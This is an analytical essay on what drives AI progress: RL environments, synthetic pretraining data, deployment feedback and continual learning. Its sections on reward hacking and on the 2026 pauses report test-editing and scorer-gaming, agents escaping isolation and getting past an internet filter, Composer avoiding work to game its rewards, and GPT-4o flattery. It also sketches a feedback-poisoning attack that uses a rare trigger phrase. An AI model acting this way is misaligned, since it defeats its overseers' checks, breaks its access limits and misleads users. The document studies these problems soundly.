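The experiments so far support transfer between related tasks. Xiaomi trained a coding agent on about 120,000 environments and says that its scores also rose on other agent tasks, maths and general reasoning. But another table in the same report makes the transfer look less general. Xiaomi trained specialists in separate domains and then taught one general model to imitate them. RL specialists were the best teachers in maths, coding and customer-service tasks. The maths specialist scored 93.9% on AIME 2025, against the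 general model's 89.3%. On three tests of expert knowledge, no specialist beat the general model, and on a test of difficult web searches, the best teacher had learned by imitation, without RL.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports similarly uneven gains over DeepSeek's previous Flash model. Scores rose from 54.4% to 74.2% on Deep-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, but only from 89.9% to 90.9% on graduate-level science questions. This is weak evidence about the effect of environments, because the science score had little room to rise and the new model may have improved for other reasons.

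Zhang warns that scores are easy to raise on tasks that resemble the training tasks. In Endless Terminals, RL greatly improved results on the project's own synthetic tasks but barely helped on a benchmark written by people, unless the model had first learned the format by imitation. Adding environments also seems to help less as their number grows. In a system called Agent-World, the average score roughly doubled as the number of environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off.

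What an environment contains can matter more than how many there are. Pandya and colleagues trained two versions of a small model on imitations of the same two websites. One set had short, self-contained tasks, and the other had tasks in which early choices affected later steps. They then tested both versions on the live sites:

| | Before training | Simple tasks | Connected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
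| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

The test had only a few dozen tasks per site, so the five-point differences on Allrecipes could come from one or two tasks. The 17-point difference on Hugging Face is less likely to be due to chance, but one site is weak evidence.

The same project found clearer transfer between skills. Practice with date pickers alone raised accuracy on unfamiliar search filters from 62.8% to 82.1%, and practice with filters alone raised accuracy on unfamiliar date pickers from 34.0% to 50.7%. On live websites, practice with both raised a model's accuracy only from 29.5% to 34.3%. These models all learned by imitating successful attempts by GPT-5.4, so the results show that good environments produce useful data, but they are weaker evidence about RL.

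### Longer tasks

In an Interconnects essay, Lambert estimated that RL tasks in mid-2025 used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per attempt and that the next generation would use 1 million to 100 million. A single right-or-wrong reward after 10 million tokens provides very little information about which decisions mattered.

Long attempts also slow training. If every update had to wait for eight-hour attempts, a 90-day run would have time for 270 updates, compared with about 8,000 in R1's training. Laboratories shorten the wait by updating the model while slow attempts are still running, which Kourabi and Patel say can double the number of updates in a given time.

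A model may become good at long tasks without training on them. Suppose a job takes 500 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the job succeeds 0.7% of the time, but at 99.9% per step it succeeds 61% of the time. Training on short tasks can therefore help a model finish longer jobs. Real agents do better than this calculation because they repair some of their mistakes.

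Lambert thinks this is how OpenAI built Deep Research, which browses the web at length to write a report. In his view, RL made the model more reliable at individual searches and calculations, and the rest of its ability came from prompting and longer running time. He is mildly pessimistic about rewarding only the final result of a very long task, partly because hard RL problems usually need many parallel attempts, which are difficult to arrange for tasks that take days.

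Longer tasks also add nothing if the extra hours are routine. In the talk *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, Garg (2026), a founder of the start-up Theta Software, argues that longer tasks help only when decisions have consequences, the outcome can be checked and the model can learn something from the reward.

### Domains that cannot be replayed

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that a domain must be "grindable" as well as have a clear way to check results. By "grindable" he means that a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Models need this because they learn so little from each attempt.

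His test case is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and programs through the screen. Checking whether an order went through is easy, yet models have improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding. A laboratory can copy a code repository a thousand times, but if it sends a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, Amazon will block them. Cloning the websites solves this problem, but in June he thought that building the clones still took too much labour. He expected fast progress once models could write good clones themselves.

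The Echoverse results, published a month later, fit that prediction quite well. Pandya and colleagues rejected live websites for RL because such sites don't reset between attempts, limit automated traffic and hide their databases. In their clones of websites, the software copies the database for each attempt and compares it before and after to check whether a booking exists. A 9-billion-parameter model's average score across 14 tests rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4, the much larger model it had imitated.

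Pandya and colleagues then ran RL in five of the clones, which raised the score on held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. They had run the starting model four times on each candidate task and kept the tasks it solved one, two or three times. A task that the model has a 50% chance of solving on each attempt passes this filter 87.5% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes only 34% of the time.

This doesn't prove that a lack of replayability held computer use back. Patel himself mentions that models see much less good visual data in pretraining. *New Frontier of AI*, an ICLR 2026 talk by Scale AI, which sells training data, attributed 70–80% of failures in a test of agents that work with images to misreading the image rather than bad reasoning. GPT-5.4 also scored only 50.4% in the cloned lodging site, where checking and resetting were both easy, so at least some of the difficulty lies in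 the tasks themselves.

Patel's argument seems stronger for work like elections and court cases, since nobody can run the same one a thousand times and the result may take months or years to arrive. Laboratory science falls in between. Kourabi and Patel say that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, while 64 attempts at a coding task cost almost nothing. Periodic Labs is building a physical laboratory anyway to supply rewards from real experiments, and it plans to try ideas in simulators first.

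Whether RL can still improve models at such work depends on how far skills transfer, and researchers disagree about that. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was asked what could keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. He suggested that models might excel at the tasks people put into training environments but do poorly at others. He thought this unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent in practice.

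Scale AI reported in a talk that agents could automate only about 2.5% of a sample of paid freelance projects. Stronger models have come out since, and repeating the test on them would give a better guide. The experiments published so far show transfer to neighbouring skills and similar software, but they don't test Patel's harder examples. He concludes that models will have to learn from real use.

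### Rewards that models learn to cheat

In the date library, a model could make the code reject every 29 February. If the hidden tests check only 2026 and 2027, this wrong fix passes and training reinforces it, even though 29 February 2028 is a real date. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the task.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) describes a cruder case, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited tests to make them pass. Anthropic greatly reduced this behaviour in Claude 4 by improving the environments, clarifying the rewards and monitoring training.

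Harder tasks make the problem worse. If a model solves a task honestly 30% of the time and cheats successfully 1% of the time, only about 3% of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If it can't solve the task at all but still cheats successfully 1% of the time, every rewarded attempt is a cheat, and the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds by cheating is 47%. A laboratory that moves to harder tasks because its model has mastered the old ones therefore also needs better checkers.

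Checkers that rely on another model's judgment are easier to fool than tests. Zhang reports that one learned checker for code responded more to the style of an agent's reasoning than to the quality of its code. Pandya and colleagues limited this risk by showing their judge only the expected result and either the database changes or the agent's final answer, so it never saw the agent's own account of what it did. Scale AI says that rubrics that adapt during training lead to less reward hacking than fixed ones written by people.

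Broken environments punish good attempts. After one round of repairs to a single environment, the score of the model Pandya and colleagues trained on it rose from 16.2% to 38.5%. A laboratory that buys tens of thousands of tasks has to check all of them for such faults, so the need for careful checking may limit growth more than the number of tasks on sale.

### The pauses of 2026

Agents can also escape their environments, and in 2026 this led both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some RL. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. This looks a lot like reward hacking, although it happened in an evaluation.

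OpenAI then paused RL on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), says its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

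These pauses delayed RL by weeks, but the next one was broader. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI would pause all other training that involves tools for its most capable models. That covers most of the agent training described in this section. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

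Stronger isolation may also make environments less useful. An agent learns more realistic work if it can install packages, reach other services and use the web, but each of these gives it another possible way to escape. DeepSeek's platform handles this with separate network rules for each sandbox, which can, for example, allow downloads from one package library and block another. Somebody still has to choose those rules for every kind of task, and a mistake can now halt a laboratory's whole RL programme.

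## Can synthetic data and larger pretraining runs make pretraining the main driver again?

Pretraining involves no tools, so OpenAI's September pause, as worded, did not cover it. Pretraining could become the main driver again without speeding up. In the invented growth table at the start, it adds 6 points a year throughout, which is 25% of the total while RL is catching up and 62% once RL has caught up. But this assumes that developers can keep quadrupling pretraining compute each year, and larger runs need more text.

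### The text limit

Pretraining compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The Chinchilla rule, a rule of thumb from 2022, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, so when compute grows fourfold, parameters and tokens should both double. If compute grows fourfold every year, a developer who needs 20 trillion tokens this year will need 160 trillion in three years.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared this growing demand with an estimate of all public human-written text. They expected training sets to reach the size of that stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers "overtrain" their models, meaning they use more tokens than the rule recommends. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an example of heavy overtraining, a model with 32 billion parameters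 trained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 680 per parameter. The team graded 6.75 trillion tokens of web text for quality, and less than 1 trillion reached the top tier.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes frontier pretraining as already shifting from being limited by compute to being limited by data. But the leading companies hold private and licensed text, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has run short of data.

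GPT-4.5 strengthened the impression that progress from pretraining had stalled. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model yet, but on maths and science tests it scored below o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model. The comparison was a poor test of the value of larger base models, because only o3-mini had reasoning training. Many commentators still concluded that making base models larger no longer brought worthwhile gains.

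### Where synthetic text gets its information

Developers can use models to generate more training text, but that text is only as useful as the information that goes into it. Rephrasing an existing page adds no facts, though it can make a poor page more useful for training. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model for phones, used a small model to rewrite 84 billion tokens of educationally poor text as textbooks, children's books or blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on better original text.

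When generated problems have checked answers, the information in them comes from the checker. For *K2-Horizon*, a program combined writing tasks with requirements such as a word limit or a forbidden word, and kept a model's response only if it met all of them. This produced 44 billion tokens, but the method, like RL, works only where a program can check the result.

Reasoning traces contain information from the stronger model that wrote them, and training a model to imitate them is called distillation. The same team had two open reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solve about 250 million maths problems, which produced 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions. Distillation is a good way to catch up, but a company that has the strongest model has no stronger one to copy.

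In self-play, a model plays against itself and the rules of the game determine the winner, so it needs neither human text nor a teacher. Shen and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which was trained without the human games that its predecessor AlphaGo had learned from and became stronger. They don't think language models can start this way yet. A language model has far more possible actions than a chess player, and an untrained one would almost never earn a reward.

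### How a team makes a hundred million programming lessons

*K2-Horizon* used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pretraining. If a developer simply asks a model for programming tasks over and over, it produces many near copies, so most of the design aims at variety:

1. A program picks one of 1,304 standard algorithms and a random snippet of 20 to 30 lines of real Python code. In an invented case, it might pick binary search and a few lines from a hotel booking system.
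2. It sets a number of "diversity knobs", such as difficulty, subject area and how vague the request should be. The algorithms and knobs alone allow 66 billion combinations.
3. GPT-OSS-120B writes a task from these ingredients, perhaps "Finding a free room takes forever, please speed it up." Five passes over 57 million code files gave 259 million usable tasks. Of these, 73% ended with "Good luck!", which the team removed.
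4. The same model solves the tasks and writes out its reasoning. The median solution has 8,600 tokens, and 11% use up the limit of 32,000.
5. The program joins task, reasoning and answer into one plain document. About 101 million of the shorter documents went into pretraining. Another 24 million went into mid-training, a later stage with longer and more carefully chosen text.

The team doesn't run the code to check it, arguing that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps and that discarding it would reduce variety. This makes sense for pretraining, but a wrong ending would do much more harm in RL, which rewards only the final answer.

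### What controlled experiments found

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on 21 billion tokens each, changing one choice at a time, and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. In most runs, half of the tokens were original web pages and half were pages that a small model had rewritten. A model trained on DCLM, the best existing web collection, without any rewriting scored 13.77 out of 100.

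| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four formats beat DCLM when mixed with original text, but only maths problems beat it without that mixing. Choosing a better rewriting model later raised the best score to 17.18. Scores varied by less than half a point across random seeds, so the gain is not noise.

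Rewriting also takes little compute. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion, and the team produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. An earlier project that used a 70-billion-parameter model needed about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens.

Part of the gain may come from practice with the format of the tests. Rewriting pages as tables, each followed by a question and answer, raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to an average over 12 tests. On two tests of common sense, the rewritten formats did worse than DCLM.

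The benefit may also shrink in larger models. Niklaus and colleagues found the same pattern in models of up to 6.2 billion parameters. But the *K2-Horizon* team fitted scaling laws to small models and predicted that the mix that was best at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three at 32 billion. The benefit of synthetic maths and instruction data rose quickly in small models and then levelled off, while web text helped more as models grew. The predicted difference between the best and worst mix was only about two points, and the team gained more from new and varied data than from adjusting the proportions.

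A Meta study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), trained over 1,000 models and measured how well they predicted text. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text. Models trained only on rephrased text were no faster. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 5- to 10-fold saving equals 14 to 20 months of compute growth. A developer gets this gain only once unless the synthetic data keep improving.

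Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested whether the gain keeps growing with more synthetic text. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million tokens of real text, plus up to 32 rewrites of each page. The rewrites lowered the loss on ordinary web text as much as 1.48 times the real text would have, and the gain levelled off at about 32 rewrites. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long "megadocument" raised the figure to 1.64. Inserting generated reasoning between the parts of the original page raised it to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off.

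If demand for text doubles every year, 1.48 times the data covers about seven months of growth and 1.80 times covers about ten. These figures come from tiny models and could be quite different at the frontier. In one test, a model five times larger gained more from the synthetic text, which is encouraging.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, went furthest by training only on synthetic text. The team expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this data scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. The team had even given those two extra training in answering questions.

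The model lagged well behind a similar Qwen model on tests of broad web knowledge, probably because its training data came from such narrow sources. When Niklaus and colleagues tested the same dataset, it scored 10.03, well below DCLM. The two results can both be right, because Wikipedia repeated 17 times is a weaker baseline than a good web crawl.

### Model collapse

The best-known argument against synthetic data is model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that when models train indiscriminately on the output of earlier models, rare events vanish from the data and the models' behaviour narrows.

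Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the documents a model generates mentions a certain rare disease, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model doesn't learn about the disease, so its own documents won't mention it either. Repeating this for ten generations would remove most facts that rare.

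The main reply is that this assumes developers throw away the real text. If they keep it, the disease reappears in every generation's training data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simplified statistical model, that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data replace all the real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when each cycle adds too little fresh real text.

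A model that avoids collapse could still stop getting better. *Context Collapse* also cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards may work better than mixing them. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), mixing them throughout left a lasting error that this order reduced, and small language models showed the same pattern. Synthetic text from a good teacher model helped even when the amount of real data was fixed, but text from a poor one hurt, and later training on real text didn't repair the damage.

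Checked answers can also stop errors from building up. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) starts each round from the same base model and trains it on all the verified data so far. Most of the 10 trillion tokens in *K2-Horizon* are not checked this way and instead depend on variety and on being mixed with natural text.

Synthetic data can easily lose variety, even in a single generation. When Niklaus and colleagues asked Qwen 3 to rewrite 10,000 pages as maths problems, 7,619 of the results began with the word "Problem". Another small model, SmolLM2, produced 1,897 different openings. Its output was better training data, although only 68% of its solutions in a smaller sample were complete.

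These remedies help less with the web, which contains more machine-written text every year. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the published remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels for what is correct. Usually none of these is true for a scraped page. Collapse looks manageable for a company that makes its own synthetic data and keeps its real text. Contamination of new web text is harder to control, and it makes the stock of human text grow more slowly than the web does.

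### Larger base models

The supposed stall may have been partly specific to OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all of its gains for 18 months came from later stages of training. They also say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs during that time. In January 2026 they wrote that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems and would now progress even faster. OpenAI has not confirmed this account. If it is right, a shortage of text can't fully explain the stall, since OpenAI's competitors faced the same shortage.

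Large pretraining runs can go wrong for reasons unrelated to data. In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, the training loss sometimes jumped, and engineers returned to an earlier saved version of the model 40 times. At one point the software restarted from the same saved version more than 40 times, and training got past the problem only after the engineers went back to an earlier one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the pretraining compute of their 2026 models, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the recent progress came from it. Open models are much better documented, but their training runs are smaller. By the formula above, the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 5% of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest runs of 2025. The team says pretraining took most of the compute for its models.

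Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that a better base model would still help even if RL remains the main source of visible gains. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and performance after RL rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute increased, so more RL did not make up for a weak base. At small budgets, pretraining for longer worked better than starting RL early, and longer pretraining also made later RL more productive.

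Pretraining and RL therefore compete for the budget, but each also raises the return on the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better base model starts 5 points ahead and gains 7 points instead of 6 from each tenfold increase in RL compute. After a thousandfold increase it is 8 points ahead, and the extra 3 points come from combining the better base with more RL. If OpenAI really used the same base model for 18 months, a new one could make its RL compute more productive, and progress from RL would appear to speed up when the cause was better pretraining.

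Synthetic data make this harder to track, because pretraining loss is comparable only between models tested on the same text. They also bring the products of RL into pretraining. The largest *K2-Horizon* model solved 92.5% of the 2026 AIME problems after mid-training and before any RL. GLM-5.1, a fully trained open model with twice as many parameters, solved 90.0% in the same test. The K2-Horizon model had been trained on over a trillion tokens of reasoning from models that had already been through RL. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI also feeds data from its RL programmes back into mid-training. Some of the gain attributed to a better base model in growth accounting would then come from RL on earlier models.

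## Can models be improved with what happens after release?

When a laboratory builds environments or generates text for training, it decides in advance what its model will practise. After release, users bring problems that the laboratory didn't choose. The model's deployment experience, meaning the records of those problems and of how its attempts turned out, could help train the next version, provided the new training doesn't erase older skills.

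### Two arguments for learning from experience

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. They also expect a strong model to outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data. They argue that it needs data that get harder as it improves, which an agent can produce by acting and observing the results. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with proof-checking software.

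They also want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of their actions, such as a language student's exam results or whether someone who ate a cake liked it. If an expert grades an agent's advice before anyone has followed it, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. A user would set a goal like getting fitter, and a learned reward function would combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's occasional ratings would correct that function when it went wrong.

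This doesn't have to involve customers. AlphaProof learned from a proof checker, and Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, uses neither pretraining nor human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital. So someone could accept the whole argument and still expect little from records of chatbot use.

In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel says that 30–50% of a laboratory's compute goes to running models for users and does nothing to improve them. He calls this a waste because real use is the only way to learn how a particular organisation works, what people there want from the model and which mistakes it tends to make.

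Simulations are also poor at imitating people. At Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, March 2026). Federico Cassano, who works on Cursor's models, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and then behaves differently.

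### A loop that runs in hours

Patel's claim is also too sweeping for the industry as a whole, because Cursor was already training on its users' reactions in 2025. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025).

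They explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the chance p that the programmer accepts it is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance averages −0.15, so the model gets a higher reward by not making the second suggestion. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used to filter out weak suggestions with a separate small model. Cursor instead changed the model that writes the suggestions.

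This kind of training requires suggestions from the version being trained, so every update makes the existing data stale. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing it and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if programmers used to accept 300 of 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Most of the gain came from the model learning when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to programmers but isn't much evidence that the model got better at programming.

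Composer, Cursor's agent model, carries out whole tasks. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The team runs a set of tests, including CursorBench, to catch serious regressions. CursorBench consists of private engineering tasks, mostly from Cursor's own code.
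5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

The method improved Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest and based on the company's own measures, and the post gives no margins of error.

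Cursor also uses feedback less directly. In his talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson describes an "outer loop" in which the team uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to find where a model is weak, then builds harder tests and training tasks for those weaknesses. An "inner loop" trains the model on the tasks. This avoids much of the replay problem, because the tasks are ordinary environments that a thousand copies of the model can attempt, but user feedback then only determines what the model practises.

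### Noisy and late signals

A programmer may reject a good suggestion after changing their mind, or accept a bad one and delete it ten minutes later. Jackson and colleagues say that these choices are such a noisy signal that they need large batches to see any progress.

Delays in feedback are harder to fix by collecting more of it. Most Composer users currently react within an hour. If an agent worked alone for a day, Cursor could release four or five new versions before the user judged the result, so the feedback would be about a version no longer in training. Waiting for that feedback would limit Cursor to one update a day. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such long tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user is judging a finished job.

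Robinson describes a way to correct individual steps of a long job. During training, the model is given a written hint at a particular point in its attempt, such as a list of the available tools after it has called one that doesn't exist. Users' written complaints could perhaps serve as hints too, though his example doesn't rely on them. Some results, such as those of drug trials, take far longer than any coding job, and Silver and Sutton note that this could naturally slow AI progress.

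### Rewards for doing nothing, and for flattery

Composer soon learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. Cursor originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail. For example, if a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success, a valid attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded one earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

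Composer also learned to avoid work by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The same zero reward for doing nothing had taught Tab useful restraint. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's cheating is easier to catch with real users. In a simulation it just produces a higher score, whereas people who need working code complain when they don't get it. That is plausible for broken tool calls but much less so for flattery, which people often like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that several changes together had weakened the signal that kept this behaviour in check, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.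 The users who tried the update before its release had liked it.

Measures of what users do after a response are safer than ratings, but developers can still choose the wrong one. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. Cursor similarly measures whether edits persist, which is closer to what Silver and Sutton mean by a grounded reward.

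### Models that shape their own data

A model trained on its users' reactions also influences which reactions it gets. Suppose programmers accept only 20% of Tab's suggestions in some rare programming language. Under the 25% rule, Tab learns to stop making suggestions in that language, so it gets no more feedback there. If training on other code later makes it good enough to pass 25%, there will be no feedback to show the improvement. Showing an occasional suggestion anyway would fix this, but it would annoy some users.

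The mix of users can change too. People who dislike a product's behavior leave, so feedback comes increasingly from those who like it. A/B tests among current users can't detect this, because the people who left aren't in either group.

Malicious users could also manipulate the feedback. An attacker with 500 accounts could accept every suggestion that installs a certain harmful package and reject all others. These votes would hardly affect the average across hundreds of millions of daily requests, but if the attacker always worked in files containing a rare phrase, nearly all the feedback for that phrase would come from the attacker. The model could learn to recommend the package there, and the tests before release would miss it unless they included the phrase. Neither Cursor post describes a defence against this.

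### What the terms allow

Companies may use only the data that their contracts allow. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* rules out training on customer data when Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and train on them. The tracking site ConductAtlas found the same terms on 9 September 2026. The consultancy Equal Experts wrote in its 2025 guidance, *Cursor*, that Free and Pro users have to turn the setting on themselves, while Cursor enforces it for Business and Enterprise accounts.

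Microsoft's GitHub takes a similar approach. Since 24 April 2026, it has used individual Copilot users' inputs, outputs and code snippets for training unless they opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The change doesn't apply to Copilot Business or Enterprise. The code editor Zed is stricter and stores a conversation for improvement only if the user rates a response.

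In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could use consumer chats to improve their models unless the user opted out, but by default they excluded data from business customers. Anthropic adopted this policy only that autumn. These terms change often, so they are a poor guide to what data a laboratory will have in two years.

This weakens Patel's argument considerably. The knowledge he values most, about how particular organisations work, is mainly in business accounts, which the default terms exclude from training. Companies might agree to training if no one else received the resulting model. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer tailored to single organisations, but what such a version learned would probably have to stay within that organisation.

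### Do more users make better models?

More users let a company detect smaller improvements. Suppose programmers accept about half of a model's suggestions, and a developer wants to confirm that a new version raises that rate by one percentage point. It needs about 20,000 suggestions from each version to distinguish the difference from chance. Confirming a gain of a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many, or about 4 million across the two versions. If every request produced a suggestion, Tab's traffic would supply these in about 15 minutes, while a rival with a hundredth of the traffic would need about a day.

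The advantage is real but grows slowly, since a company with a hundred times the traffic can detect gains only ten times smaller. It matters most for rare situations that a small company almost never sees. Patel himself expects diminishing returns, arguing in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. He also observes that earlier supposed advantages of this kind, such as having many chatbot users, did little to reduce competition between the leading companies.

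Cursor emphasises compute when explaining its progress. When it announced a training partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, it said that Composer 1.5 had scaled RL by over 20 times, that each increase in compute had produced a more capable model, and that compute was now its bottleneck. Cursor evidently still needed more compute despite having a great deal of user feedback.

### Do the gains spread?

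There is very little evidence that these gains extend beyond the product. All the improvements for Tab and for real-time RL on Composer were measured among Cursor's users working in Cursor, and most are in behaviour close to what the training rewarded.

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is less promising than it first looks. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on software engineering at a fraction of the price. But it started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, and Robinson attributes its progress to more environments, new training methods and harder tasks. He describes its improvement on Artificial Analysis, an independent index of general ability, as modest. Cursor plans to pretrain a model from scratch on broader data to make it good outside coding.

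A fairer test would train two copies of the same model with the same amount of compute, one on user feedback and the other in ordinary environments, and compare them on work from a different product. Cursor's posts report no such experiment. For deployment experience, the growth formula requires both the growth in supply and the gain in general capability from each tenfold increase. The supply is growing quickly, with Jackson and colleagues citing 10- to 100-fold increases in the volume of model use, but the gain will remain unknown until someone runs such an experiment.

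## Do models need to keep learning in their weights, or is a long context enough?

Cursor's Composer only has to write code. A model that learned on the job for thousands of different employers would have to learn new skills every day and keep all the old ones. So far, training a model on something new has tended to damage what it already knows.

Researchers disagree about whether models need to keep learning in their weights. If a long enough context is sufficient, learning on the job would come from scaling methods that laboratories already use, and continual learning would not be a separate driver of progress. If models have to store experience in their weights, progress depends on newer methods, whose published tests have used small models.

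### How new training erases old knowledge

Researchers first described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks in the 1980s. A model with only two weights, a and b, can show it. The model predicts that sending a heavy parcel costs a by ordinary post and a + b by express. The true prices are $9 and $10.

Suppose the model starts with both weights at zero and trains only on express parcels. Both weights affect the price equally, so both rise to 5 and the express price comes out right. Then it trains only on ordinary parcels. Only a affects their price, so training raises a to 9 and leaves b at 5. The ordinary price is now right, but the express price has risen to $14. Setting a to 9 and b to 1 would get both prices right, but training on ordinary parcels alone doesn't change b.

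An article from IBM groups the older remedies into replay, limits on changing important weights, and added capacity. Applied to the parcel model, they give these results:

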